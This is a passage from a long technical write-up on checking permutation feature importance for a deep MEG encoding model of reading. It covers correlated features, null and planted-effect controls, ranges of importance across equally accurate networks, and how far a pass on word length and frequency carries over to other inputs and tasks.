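| Conditional shuffle | How much it depends on the part of the feature that the others do not predict | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0 |
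| Refitting | How much accuracy a new network would lose without the feature | 0.018 | 0.007 | −0.0008 |

The score is negative because a new network trained on length alone could learn the correct weight of 0.06, and would then predict slightly better than the old one.

Refitting gives lower scores than the conditional shuffle because the shuffle gives the network wrong values, which add noise to its predictions. Refitting avoids this noise. Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear models, the rise in squared error from a conditional shuffle is about twice the rise from refitting. Here the error rises by 0.0055 with the shuffle and 0.0028 with refitting.

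None of these methods measures how much length and frequency contribute together. Their scores for the two features add up to 0.069, 0.046 and 0.025, while a network without either feature would lose the whole 0.087. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated features as a pair and then retraining. A simpler check is to shuffle the pairs without retraining, so that each word gets a combination of length and frequency that belongs to another real word.

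### Whether conditional scores are too low

Zhu and Apley consider underestimating a feature as serious a problem as extrapolating. In a linear model, the conditional score, measured as a rise in squared error, is the unrestricted score multiplied by 1 − *ρ*². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the score, and 0.99 leaves 2%. Two features could both have large effects and still score almost nothing because they carry nearly the same information. Chamma and colleagues acknowledge this, but they regard it as part of what conditional importance means.

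The objection has some merit in reading research, because an experimenter could weaken the correlation by choosing short rare words and long common ones. The network's full weight on length would then help predict the results, and the conditional score would understate that weight. With a correlation of −0.48, the reduction is modest, since 77% of the squared-error score remains.

Zhu and Apley's own method uses accumulated local effects. To score length, the analyst takes words of four or five letters, changes their length from four to five, and records how much the network's prediction changes. The analyst then repeats this for five to six letters, and so on. Adding up these changes gives a curve for the effect of length, and the variance of that curve is the importance score. In the example with two real effects, length would score 0.06² and frequency 0.04², however strongly the two are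 correlated. Each word's length changes by only about one letter, so there is little extrapolation.

This method never compares the predictions with the recording. In the example where frequency has no effect, it would give frequency a small positive score of 0.0001 because the network does use it. The score therefore reflects the network's use of frequency, but it can't show whether frequency helps to predict the brain's response.

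Researchers disagree about how important correlated features should be, even in a simulation. Hooker and Mentch expected the two correlated features to rank equally with the other features that had a coefficient of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues used the same simulation but counted only the information unique to each feature, so their correct value was 0.033 for the correlated pair and 0.176 for the other three. A method that gave all five features the same score would therefore be correct only by Hooker and Mentch's standard.

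The disagreement resembles the earlier choice between explaining the model and explaining the data. In *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) likewise separate a feature's role in one model from its value to any good model. They wanted to measure the latter because people planning HIV vaccine trials must decide what information to collect about participants.

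A conditional score can't replace an unrestricted one, because it can be zero even for a feature the network relies on. As an extreme case, suppose the signal depends only on length, with a weight of 0.06, but the network has learned to use only frequency, with a weight of −0.0288. Its *R* is 0.0288. An unrestricted shuffle of frequency reduces this to zero, so frequency gets a ΔR of 0.029. A conditional shuffle gives frequency a ΔR of zero, because frequency carries no information about the signal beyond what length already provides.

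The same applies to the smaller false positive of 0.0004, which is false as a claim about the brain but accurate for the network, since the network does use frequency. The reading test covers both the network and the brain, so it makes sense to report the unrestricted score for the network and a conditional or refitted score for the comparison with the brain.

### How far the correlation threatens the DRE result

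The correlation between word length and word frequency probably does not explain the published peaks. It is the same at every sensor and moment, so in a linear model, switching to a conditional shuffle would multiply every squared-error score by 0.77 and leave the peaks where they were. If frequency appeared important only because it correlates with length, the two should peak at the same time and place, but they do not.

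The linear TRF had the same pattern of peaks, so extrapolation is unlikely to have caused them. This match doesn't rule out false credit, because the proof by Chamma and colleagues also applies to linear models. For frequency, the analysis by Huizeling and colleagues is better evidence, because its peak at about 400 ms shows what frequency added to a model that already included word length.

The correlation matters more for the size of the scores and for weak effects. A small importance score for frequency at the back of the head at 150 ms, where length has a strong effect, could come from the network giving length slightly too little weight. This would not change the verdict, because the written specification makes no prediction for frequency at that time, but it would matter to a neuroscientist using the map as evidence of an early response to frequency.

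The most useful reanalysis would repeat the shuffles within bands on the DRE, without retraining it. If the network treats length and frequency linearly, both ΔR scores should fall by about a quarter at a place where *R* is 0.20. In a network that receives only word features, as in the worked example, the scores should fall by about a third. If the peaks stay in place and shrink by roughly this much, the correlation did not produce them. If the frequency peak almost disappears, either extrapolation or false credit could have produced it.

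The analyst could distinguish extrapolation from false credit by training several networks from different starting weights and comparing their predictions for shuffled words. If the predictions are similar for plausible combinations of length and frequency but differ for long, very common words, extrapolation is the likely problem. If they are similar for both and the conditional score is still close to zero, false credit is more likely.

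The conditional score for length depends on which other features the analyst holds constant. Display time has a correlation of 0.88 with length, so holding it constant too leaves less than a quarter of the variance in length to shuffle. In the worked example, this would lower the score for length from 0.032 to below 0.01. At 150 ms there is no reason to hold display time constant, because no word has disappeared yet. After about 350 ms, doing so is the only way to separate the effect of the number of letters from the effect of the word's disappearance.

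Retraining the DRE without length, and then without frequency, would show what each adds to the prediction. With the weights from the worked example and an *R* of 0.20, removing length would lower *R* by about 0.007 and removing frequency would lower it by about 0.003. Retraining alone could change *R* by that much, so the analyst would need to compare averages over several networks of each kind.

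## Adding controls that a wrong method would fail

A method that gave every feature a positive score could pass most of the reading test if its peaks were in the right places. The written specification has only one row where importance should be close to zero, and it covers the first 50 ms, before a word can affect the cortex. Finding the effects of word length and frequency shows that permutation importance can detect real effects. Controls test whether it also gives zero when there is no effect.

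Most of these controls require training a new network, because they add inputs or change the training data. One network can take several extra inputs at once, so controls that add inputs can share a training run.

### Features that cannot affect the brain

The simplest control is a random number. The analyst draws a new one each time a word appears, feeds it to the network in the same way as word length, and computes its importance score. As explained earlier, the correct score on held-out words is zero on average, even if the network has learned to use the number.

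If a feature has no effect anywhere, every significant point in its map is a false positive. If the analyst controls the false discovery rate at 5%, about 19 out of 20 random features should therefore produce an empty map. Testing ten random features takes little more work than testing one, and it shows whether a false patch was due to chance.

Failing this control indicates a problem with the procedure, because the network alone cannot cause a failure. If the random feature scores zero at 150 ms but above zero after 350 ms, the script has probably moved whole pulses between words, which gives the inputs conflicting times for when a word disappears. If false points appear across the whole map, the problem is more likely in the statistical test or the correction for multiple tests.

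A variation gives each word in each sentence the same random number for all readers, to test for overlap between the training and test data. If other readers' recordings of a test sentence were in the training data, the network could use the number to look up the average response to that word, and the number would become important. If all the test sentences are new, the number's importance should again be about zero. The readers share only about 800 held-out words, so a chance match between the numbers and the brain's responses would affect every reader's result. The analyst should therefore repeat the test with several sets of numbers.

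A harder control is a feature that has no effect but correlates with word length, as frequency does:

$$n=-0.48\,L+0.877\,e$$

Here *L* is word length, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and *e* is a new random number on the same scale. This gives *n* a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.48 with length. Like frequency, *n* tends to be low for long words, but it carries no information about the brain beyond what length provides.

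With a conditional shuffle, *n* should score zero. An unrestricted shuffle may give it a small positive score if the network has learned slightly the wrong weight for length. In the earlier example that score was 0.0004, which would be undetectable at a single sensor and moment because chance variation in the average over 99 readers would be about 0.0008. The analyst should average the scores across sensors at the back of the head from 100 to 200 ms, where length has its strongest effect and false credit should be largest.

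If only the unrestricted score is positive, the correlation explains it. If the conditional score is positive too, the second model, which predicts *n* from the other features, is probably poor. The score of *n* is also a useful baseline for frequency. An apparent frequency effect at the back of the head at 150 ms is weak evidence if *n* scores just as high there.

One null feature isn't enough to estimate an error rate, because it gives a single result: it passes the threshold or it doesn't. Chamma and colleagues could estimate the rate in their first experiment because each simulated dataset had 95 irrelevant features and they ran the experiment 100 times. An analyst with one set of recordings can add ten or twenty versions of *n*, each with its own random part, and count how many pass the threshold.

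### Importance before the word appears

The DRE starts predicting 167 ms before the word appears, so the importance map includes a period when the word's length should not matter. If the analyst shuffles only the target word's length, most scores in this period should be exactly zero, because the network processes its input forward in time and has not yet received the length.

The exception is a short stretch just before onset. Chehab and colleagues used convolutions that span four time points. If both layers also move two points at a time, each step of the recurrent layers draws on ten time points, and the transposed convolutions spread its output over ten. A word's length could then affect predictions up to nine points, or 75 ms, before the word appears. That leaves about 11 time points at every sensor where any score other than zero is an error. If one appears, the script may have lined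 up the words with the wrong recordings, shuffled more than the target word, or left on random noise that the network uses only in training.

If the analyst shuffles the length of every word in the segment, importance before a word's onset can be real. At 100 ms before onset, the previous word had appeared about 550 ms earlier on average, and the brain may still be responding to it or to its disappearance. The first word of each sequence has no word before it, so its scores before it appears should still be zero.

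This control also detects the faulty script that never runs the network. In ordinary sentences, long nouns often follow short articles, so the signal just before a long word tends to contain the response to a short one. The script would therefore report importance for a word that has not appeared yet. This effect should be much weaker in the scrambled lists.

### Recordings paired with the wrong words

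For this control, the analyst gives each training segment the word features of another segment from the same reader, but leaves the earlier MEG with its own recording. The network can still learn to predict ongoing brain rhythms from the earlier MEG, so its overall accuracy should remain well above zero, but it can't learn how the brain responds to word length or frequency. The difference between its accuracy and the normal network's gives a rough estimate of how much the word features improve prediction beyond what the earlier MEG provides.

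The analyst then computes importance on *correctly* paired test words. All the word features should score close to zero. If the map still has a length peak at 150 ms at the back of the head, the script is taking the effect from the recordings rather than the network. Mismatching the test words as well would hide this error, because the peak would disappear even with the faulty script.

The scores won't be exactly zero in every network. With 191,000 segments, a weight learned from noise would typically be about 0.0023. If the true weight for length is 0.06 and the network's *R* is 0.20, a weight of that size produces a ΔR of about 0.0007, either positive or negative, compared with 0.018 in a properly trained network.

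The problem is much worse in a network that receives only word features. If it predicts only 0.0023 × length, its *R* is 0.06, the same as with the correct weight, because correlation ignores the size of the predictions. Shuffling length then gives a ΔR of 0.06. Another network might learn −0.0023 and get a ΔR of −0.06. For such networks, the analyst should use squared error, which barely changes when the weight is this small, or average over several networks so that the positive and negative scores cancel. An untrained network has the same problem, because its random weights can also produce predictions that rise with word length by chance.

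### An effect added to real recordings

Null features test for false alarms. To find out what the method misses, the analyst can plant an effect of known size in the real recordings. The steps are:

1. Draw a random number *z*, with mean 0 and variance 1, each time a word appears.
2. Choose a place and time where neither length nor frequency has an expected effect, such as the right side of the head at 250 ms.
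3. Scale the signal there to variance 1 and add 0.04 × *z* to it, fading out over neighbouring sensors and moments.
4. Do this in both the training and the test data, and give *z* to the network as an extra feature.
5. Train the network and compute the importance of *z*.

The scores should peak at the chosen place and time and be about zero elsewhere. If the network learns the full weight of 0.04, shuffling *z* should raise the squared error by 2 × 0.04², or 0.0032. In a network with an *R* of 0.20, ΔR should be 0.008.

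If the score is too low, the analyst can find out whether the network or the scoring is responsible. When the true weight is *w* and the network has learned *ŵ*, shuffling *z* has these effects:

$$\text{rise in squared error}=2w\hat w,\qquad \text{mean squared change in predictions}=2\hat w^2$$

With a learned weight of 0.03, the error rises by 0.0024 and the predictions change by 0.0018. Dividing the change in predictions by the rise in error gives 0.75, the share of the effect that the network has learned. The score is then low because the network learned too little, and permutation importance has measured this correctly.

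Planting effects of different sizes shows how weak an effect the test can detect. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.02 gave a ΔR about four standard errors above zero. At the same *R* of 0.20, a weight of 0.01 gives a ΔR of 0.0005, or about two standard errors, which is unlikely to remain significant after correction for 70,980 tests. An empty map for a real feature therefore can't rule out an effect of that size.

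A planted effect can also test whether permutation importance detects a nonlinear effect in the DRE, which the published maps could not do. The analyst would add 0.04 × (*z*² − 1)/√2 to the signal, which raises it for both very high and very low values of *z*. A linear model would give *z* a weight of about zero. If the DRE learns the curve, the importance score for *z* should be the same as for the straight-line effect.

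### Signals and networks built for the test

In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) used fully simulated EEG to test 12 methods that produce heat maps for individual predictions. They generated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes, trained convolutional networks to classify them, and checked whether the maps highlighted the right times, frequencies or electrodes.

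The four classes in the timing test differed in when a brain wave occurred, whether it was positive or negative, and where it came from. Each class had 10,000 recordings. The researchers added noise at five levels, from −3.5 to −23 decibels. The noise in the reading data was estimated to be ten times as large as the signal, which corresponds to −20 decibels. At −19 decibels, the network still classified 85% of the recordings correctly, compared with 25% by chance.

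They also repeated the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, using random class labels as well as random weights. A good method should produce a very different map when either is randomised. Saliency, the most common method in the EEG papers they reviewed, found the right features fairly well, but its maps barely changed in the randomisation test. The same was true of Guided Backpropagation in the timing test. Both methods could have passed a test that only checked for known effects.

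GradCAM++ was among the least reliable methods. Its predecessor, GradCAM, responded properly to randomisation but was bad at timing. GradCAM takes its map from the last convolutional layer, where the network has already merged neighbouring time points. DeepLift, which compares the network's response to an input with its response to a neutral one, did best overall. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Input × Gradient were close behind.

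None of the 12 methods was permutation importance, and none of the networks had recurrent layers. The study is therefore better evidence for using randomised controls than for any particular score for the DRE.

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, tested an importance score that is a by-product of training. They simulated EEG with the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations for the activity of a small column of cortex. A network estimated four parameters of the equations, such as connection strength, from seven features of the signal. A small additional network multiplied each feature by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. Researchers sometimes take a high gate value as a sign that the feature is important.

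To check this, Deshmukh and colleagues removed each feature in turn and retrained the network, repeating the experiment nine times with new simulated training data. When they removed total signal power, the share of variance explained fell by 0.210, about five times as much as when they removed any other feature. Yet total power ranked last or second to last of the seven features by gate score. The rank correlation between the gate scores and the drops in variance explained was −0.61 when the gates were independent and −0.56 when they had to add up to one. The network with independent gates was as accurate as the one without gates, so poor training does not explain the disagreement.

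Retraining may have understated the importance of two features that the gates favoured. Dominant frequency and a measure called Hjorth mobility both reflect how fast the signal fluctuates, so a network might use both but still manage without either one alone. This overlap can't explain the result for total power, which no other feature could replace. A likelier explanation is that later layers can multiply a feature back up after a gate has shrunk it. All nine runs gave a negative correlation, so checking that a score stays the same after retraining would not have exposed the problem.

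The network in that study learned its weights from data, so it was still uncertain which inputs it used. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by setting the weights themselves. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and outputs the most common one. Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally, so the correct heat map is known. They scored each method from 0 to 1, combining the share of the highlighted area that was relevant with the share of the relevant area that was highlighted, and set the pass mark at 0.5.

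Several methods passed only under certain conditions:

| Method | How it works | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Divides the prediction among the pixels | When the sign of the score was ignored | When it had to separate pixels that counted for and against a colour |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to the network's answers when parts of the image are hidden | With two of three ways of dividing up the image | With the third |
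| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the network's sensitivity between a blank image and the real one | When the blank image had the true background colour | When it was black |
| Occlusion | Covers part of the image with one colour | With the true background colour | With black |

Occlusion is the closest of these to permutation importance, because it also replaces part of the input and runs the network again. The true background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255 for red, green and blue), so even a small error in the replacement colour was enough to make occlusion fail. Permutation importance doesn't need a single replacement value, because it gives each word the real length of another word, but it can still create combinations that the network has never seen.

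Extrapolation to unfamiliar inputs can distort a test of an importance score as well as the score itself. Zhang and colleagues tested a common way of ranking explanation methods, which inserts the most important pixels first and measures how the network's output changes. This ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the correct one in their ordinary network, but only 0.02 in a version that responds unpredictably to colours outside the training data.

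Real EEG has no known correct importance map to compare a method's output with. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) checked whether the parts of a recording that a method rated as important were associated with the largest drops in a network's confidence. The correlations were positive for all six methods on one large EEG network, but low for all of them on another. For LIME and Occlusion, the correlation changed sign between networks. A low correlation on this check could be due to the method, the network or the check itself.

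The correct answer is known in simulated EEG, but simulations leave out much of what real recordings contain, including many of the disturbances from muscles and equipment. A method might fail only when those are present. The reading data contain them, but the expected effects may be slightly wrong. Adding a known effect to the reading data tests the method against real noise, although the added effect is still simpler than most brain responses. It makes sense to start with a clean simulation, because a method that fails it is a poor candidate for the reading test.

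### Equally accurate networks with different scores

Even when a score is faithful, it describes only one network. This is why Fisher and colleagues recommend reporting the range of a feature's importance across all models of a given type that predict almost as well as a reference model. They call this collection of models the Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently, and they call the range model class reliance. Its two ends are:

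$$\text{lowest}=\min_{m}\frac{S(m)}{L(m)},\qquad \text{highest}=\max_{m}\frac{S(m)}{L(m)}$$

Here *L(m)* is the normal loss of model *m*, and *S(m)* is its loss after the shuffle. The minimum and maximum are over all models whose normal loss exceeds the reference model's by at most a chosen margin. If the minimum is well above 1, all of these models rely on the feature. If the maximum is close to 1, none of them relies on it much.

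Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect its formula, so they studied models that predict the score. Among models whose loss was within about 10% of the reference model's, shuffling race and sex multiplied the loss by 1.00 to 1.56. For age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. Some good models therefore didn't rely on race and sex, but all of them relied on the group containing age, prior offences and charge. The reference model alone gave 1.09 and 2.78, which don't show how much other models might differ.

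A 10% margin on squared error would be useless for the reading data. In the worked example where length and frequency both have effects, the correct network has a squared error of 0.9925 on a signal with variance 1. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, which is less than 1% higher. It would therefore count as a good model, and every range would include no reliance. The margin should be a share of the variance that the network explains. The table shows what can happen when a linear network is allowed to explain about 5% less variance than the correct one.

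| Network | Weight for length | Weight for frequency | *R* | Rise in squared error, length shuffled | Rise in squared error, frequency shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.060 | −0.040 | 0.087 | 0.0072 | 0.0032 |
| Relies more on length | 0.081 | −0.023 | 0.085 | 0.0110 | 0.0014 |
| Relies more on frequency | 0.039 | −0.055 | 0.085 | 0.0041 | 0.0055 |

The last two networks are equally accurate, but length is about eight times as important as frequency in one and less important than frequency in the other. All the scores are faithful. With this much data, an ordinary linear fit would probably come closer to the correct weights, but penalizing large weights or stopping training early could move a network away from them.

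Listing a separate range for each feature would not show how their importances vary together. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, suggest plotting each good model as a point, with one feature's importance on each axis. If the points slope downwards, models that rely less on one feature rely more on the other, as in the table. An upward slope means that one feature is important only when the other is too.

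Nobody can list every good neural network, but an analyst can sample some of them:

1. Choose the margin before computing any importance scores.
2. Train perhaps 20 networks with different starting weights, and some with different sizes or penalties.
3. Keep those whose accuracy on the validation data is within the margin.
4. Compute the importance of length and frequency for each one on the same test words.
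5. Report the lowest, highest and middle scores, the number of networks, and a plot of the two features together.

In an invented example, ΔR for length at the back of the head at 150 ms was 0.018 in the middle network and ranged from 0.012 to 0.024 across all 16 networks within 5% of the best. If even the lowest score is clearly above zero, the finding does not depend on choosing one particular network.

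The true range will usually be wider, because ordinary training optimizes for accuracy, not for extreme reliance on a feature. For linear models, Fisher and colleagues find the ends of the range by minimizing combinations of the normal loss and the loss after shuffling. An analyst could try the same with the DRE by adding some of the shuffled loss to the training objective, which favours networks that rely less on length, or subtracting some, which favours networks that rely more on it. This may widen the sample, but it does not guarantee finding the ends.

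The range can also depend heavily on the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 examples 500 times and found all the good decision trees for each sample. For one feature, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, which suggests that good models can ignore it, and 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which makes it look essential. They recommend averaging over the samples and reporting the whole distribution of scores. In four simulations, this separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, although some simpler methods did so too.

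Their exact method requires a list of all the good models, which is possible for small decision trees and linear models but not for the DRE. An approximate version would draw sentences at random with replacement, train several networks on each sample, and report the share of networks in which length scores above a chosen value. The analyst should resample whole sentences and keep the test sentences out of every sample.

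### Interpreting the results together

The controls are most useful together, because a good score, a faulty script or data leakage can each produce the same word-length peak at 150 ms. The table assumes that the network predicts new words better than chance.

| Known effects | Result of the controls | Likely diagnosis | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Null features at zero, mismatched network at zero, planted effect found | The scores work for this network and for effects at least as large as the planted one | Report the range over retrained networks |
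| Found | Random feature flagged | Whole pulses moved, or an error in the statistics | Shuffle only the number and check the correction for multiple tests |
| Found | Random feature flagged only when its values are the same for all readers | Test sentences leaked into the training data | Split the data by sentence and retrain |
| Found | Correlated null feature flagged by the unrestricted shuffle only | False credit from the correlation with length | Use conditional scores for claims about the brain |
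| Found | Importance more than 75 ms before onset when only the target word is shuffled | Misaligned words, or a script that does not use the network properly | Correct the script before interpreting any peak |
| Found | Same map from networks trained on mismatched words | The script measures the recordings and not the network | Discard the scores |
| Found in some networks only | Null features at zero, similar accuracy in all networks | Networks can replace one feature with another | Plot length against frequency and report the full range |
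| Missed | Planted effect found at the right size | The real effect is weaker than expected, or the network gets the information from another input | Check the TRF weights and shuffle length and frequency as a pair |
| Missed | Planted effect missed, predictions hardly change after shuffling | The network did not learn the effects | Improve the training before judging the score |
| Missed | Planted effect missed, predictions change but accuracy does not | The network learned noise, or the script compares predictions with the wrong recordings | Check the alignment, then compare scores on training and test words |

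## Deciding what a pass says about other inputs

Neuroscientists already know that the brain responds to word length and word frequency. Testing permutation importance on these inputs matters because researchers would like to use the same scores for inputs whose effects are still unknown, such as how concrete a word's meaning is. But those inputs can differ from length and frequency in ways that affect the scores.

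### From known effects to unknown ones

The argument for trusting the scores elsewhere goes like this:

1. The scores for word length and word frequency matched the expected effects.
2. They matched because they were faithful to the network, and not through luck or an error in the script.
3. Whatever made them faithful in the reading test also holds for the new input.
4. Shuffling the new input removes the information that the researcher is asking about.
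5. The network has learned the brain's real response to that information.
6. Therefore, the score for the new input is evidence about the brain.

The analyst can observe the match directly, but the later premises need separate support. Someone who only wants to know what the network uses doesn't have to assume that the network is right about the brain.

A pass on some features gives some reason to trust the scores for others. Permutation importance runs the same calculation for every feature, so a script that matched words to the wrong recordings would spoil the scores for both concreteness and length. A pass makes such errors less likely for both. Hooker and Mentch also proved a formula for the method that covers any feature in a linear model. People trust a thermometer at 37 degrees after checking it in melting ice and boiling water, partly because they know that the liquid expands steadily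 in between. That check gives them little reason to trust it at 400 degrees, where the liquid might boil.

### How far a pass should move the odds

We call a method sound if its scores are faithful in cases like the reading test. A sound method can still fail the test, for instance because the network never learned the frequency effect, and a method whose scores only reflect where the network predicts well can pass despite being unsound.

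If *p* is the probability that the method is sound before the test, and *q* is the share of unsound methods that pass, a sound method that passes 95% of the time gives

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p+q\,(1-p)}$$

If 60% of unsound methods pass, a pass raises the probability that a method is sound from 50% to 61%. If controls such as random features and mismatched recordings reduce the share of unsound methods that pass to 10%, a pass raises that probability from 50% to 90%.

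| Probability before the test | After a pass without controls | After a pass with controls | After a fail without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 70% | 3% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% | 11% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% | 33% |

Without controls, a fail changes the probability that a method is sound much more than a pass does, because sound methods rarely fail. Controls are worth including even if sound methods sometimes fail them. If they lowered a sound method's pass rate from 95% to 85%, a pass would still raise the probability that a method is sound from 50% to 89%.

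About five independent tests without controls would provide as much evidence as one test with controls. The tests of word length and word frequency aren't independent, since the same network, script and recordings produced both scores.

These rates are invented, but a researcher could estimate the 60% by writing a dozen deliberately faulty scoring scripts, running them all through the test and counting how many pass. One script might shuffle the wrong column, and another might use an untrained network.

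Confidence in a new result is lower than confidence in the method, because the result also depends on the network having learned the real response and on the conditions that made the scores faithful still holding. For example, a method might be 90% likely to be sound after a pass. For a new feature in the same network, the conditions might have a 90% chance of still holding, and the network might have an 80% chance of having learned the real response. The probability that all three are true is then 65%. If the new input is so different that the conditions have only a 50% chance of holding, the probability falls to 36%.

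### When faithful scores agree less with the brain

The calculation assumes that sound methods pass more often than unsound ones. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2022) reports a case where this might not be true.

The researchers trained networks to identify what a person was doing or feeling from an fMRI scan. In one dataset, people moved their tongue, fingers or toes; in another, they looked at faces, places, tools or body parts; and a third involved painful heat and photos of an ex-partner. The networks identified 84.5 to 95.6% of the test scans correctly. The researchers then applied nine methods that produce a heat map for each prediction, showing which voxels (small cubes of brain) mattered for that prediction.

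They measured each map's agreement with the brain by comparing it with a standard linear analysis of the same scans. They measured its faithfulness by setting the highest-rated voxels to zero and counting how many they had to remove before the network's accuracy fell to chance. If a map is faithful, removing a few voxels should be enough.

The more faithful methods generally agreed less with the standard brain maps. DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation were among the most faithful. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM agreed best with the brain maps but were less faithful. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. For example, moving the tongue activates a large cluster of voxels, but a network can recognise the movement from a few of them. A faithful map shows only those few voxels instead of the whole cluster found by the standard analysis.

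In that situation, a pass could count against the method. If 50% of sound methods and 70% of unsound ones matched the brain maps, a match would lower the probability that a method is sound from 50% to 42%. One weakness in the evidence is that scans with thousands of voxels set to zero are unlike anything in the training data, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from extrapolation.

Thomas and colleagues recommend the more faithful methods for understanding the network and the less faithful ones for understanding the brain. The second recommendation is hard to apply to a new effect, because it is based on the less faithful maps' resemblance to the results of a linear analysis, which a researcher can simply run.

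The reading test is less exposed to this problem because it uses an encoding model. In a decoder, the brain signals are inputs, and the network can ignore any that are redundant. The DRE has to predict the signal at every sensor, so it can't leave out half of a response even if the other half carries the same information. The word features can still be redundant, but there are only four, and length and frequency are only moderately correlated. The finding by Thomas and colleagues matters more with a larger number of overlapping inputs.

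### New words in the same task

The smallest extrapolation is from the test words to other Dutch words that people read in the same way. The network, script and features stay the same, so there is little reason to doubt that the scores are still faithful.

The scores can change in size, however, because they depend on how much length varies among the words. If the new words have half the spread in length, shuffling length raises the squared error by only a quarter as much.

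Very long words are a bigger concern. Dutch writes compounds as one word, so a new text can easily contain words longer than any in the 360 training sentences. The network has to extrapolate for these words, and the scores will accurately reflect that extrapolation, whether it is right or wrong.

### Features without a known answer

The analyst might next retrain the DRE with concreteness as a fifth feature. The reading test has shown that the method can detect real effects in this kind of network. It provides less evidence about how often the method reports effects that don't exist, and that error rate matters a lot when most candidate features have no effect.

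Suppose a laboratory tests 20 new features, four of which affect the brain. If the method detects 80% of real effects and wrongly flags 5% of the other features, it should find 3.2 real effects and 0.8 false ones on average, so about 80% of its findings are correct. If correlations with length and frequency raise the false positive rate to 20%, it should also find 3.2 false effects, and only about half of its findings are correct. The method would pass the reading test equally well in both cases.

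The new feature may also correlate more strongly with the old ones than length does with frequency. The number of syllables, for example, would share most of its variance with length. A conditional shuffle would then have little variation left to permute, and equally accurate networks could split importance between the two features very differently.

An analyst who knows an effect should be there also has a reason to look again when the map is empty. Without that knowledge, the analyst might accept the empty map even if the network had failed to learn a real response.

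### Other tasks

The correct result can depend on the task. A reader can see the length of *papegaai* at once, but a spoken word takes several hundred milliseconds to finish, so a listener does not yet know its length at 150 ms. A peak for length at that time would therefore be reassuring in a reading experiment but suspicious in a listening one.

Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*, measured what a network uses when people listen to stories. Their network is a decoder. It receives three seconds of MEG and picks the matching piece of audio from 1,005 candidates, and it is right 39.8% of the time. As with other decoders, there is no word length input to shuffle, so the researchers replaced parts of the brain signal instead. For vowels, the procedure was:

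1. Find the parts of a three-second recording in which the listener heard a vowel.
2. Replace them with recordings of the same listener hearing vowels elsewhere in the story, and note how high the correct audio ranks.
3. Start again from the original, but use recordings of the listener hearing other speech sounds.
4. Subtract the first rank from the second.

If the correct audio ranks 30th after the first replacement and 69th after the second, the difference is 39. Both versions contain real MEG from the same person and have the same cuts, so subtracting should largely remove the damage from cutting and leave the effect of losing the vowels.

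Semenkov and colleagues tested 19 features, and 15 contributed. Silence had the largest effect, at about 76 places, followed by loudness at 61, vowels at 39 and sudden changes in the sound at 36. Surprising words had a smaller effect of 7. They warn against comparing these numbers directly, because a silence can fill much more of a recording than the start of a word does. The features also overlap, so an effect attributed to one may partly come from another.

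Rare words had no positive effect. The decoder matches brain activity to sound, and word frequency may help little with that even if the listener's brain responds to it. So the lack of a frequency effect like the one found in reading experiments is not necessarily a failure.

The effect reversed for lists of words in random order. When the researchers replaced brain activity from these lists with activity from ordinary narrative, the correct audio moved up about 18 places. The effect was negative in all six networks they trained. They conclude that the brain signal carries less recoverable information about the sound when the words don't form sentences. Alternatively, the decoder may have learned mainly from narrative and be better at using that kind of signal. Either way, a score from connected speech doesn't necessarily apply to word lists.

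The Dutch readers saw both sentences and scrambled lists, so an analyst can compute separate scores for each and compare them. Semenkov and colleagues used only one set of stories and 27 listeners, so the pattern could also differ for other material.

The network's predictions may also be wrong on a new task. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) tested this for TRIBE v2 in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. They trained it on fMRI from 25 people who watched videos or listened to stories, then gave it pictures and sentences from classic experiments that were not part of its training. For each experiment, they compared the predicted difference between two conditions with the difference measured in volunteers.

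| Experiment | What TRIBE v2 recovered |
|---|---|
| Pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters | The brain area known for each category |
| Speech compared with other sounds | Language areas, but less strongly in the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
| Sentences about emotional pain compared with physical pain | The temporo-parietal junction and the middle temporal gyrus |
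| Sentences compared with word lists | A stronger response on the left, and in regions that process meaning |
| Complex sentences compared with simple ones | A stronger response on the left, and in regions that process grammar |

The main text describes no experiment in which the model failed completely, but the researchers repeated only some of the experiments in the collection they drew on, so these results don't give a success rate. They also turned written sentences into speech before giving them to the model, so its predicted response to a sentence started in the primary auditory cortex, where a reader's response should not start. Comparing the predicted responses to two kinds of sentence removes much of this error, because both responses contain it.

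These experiments tested the model's predictions, not importance scores. A network can correctly predict the response to faces even when an importance score is wrong about how it does so. TRIBE v2's results therefore support the premise that a network can learn real brain responses that carry over to new tasks, but they aren't evidence that permutation importance carries over. The experiments also didn't test the effects of word length or frequency.

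A relation learned from one source of text can weaken with another, even when the task stays the same. Bracher, Intes and Radev (2026), in *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, asked two language models to write news headlines with set levels of six qualities, including formality and certainty. They used TRIBE v2 to simulate brain responses to the headlines, with no human brain involved, and trained a second network to recover the six levels from the simulated activity. This second network did worse on headlines from a language model whose writing it had not seen in training.

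### Word embeddings

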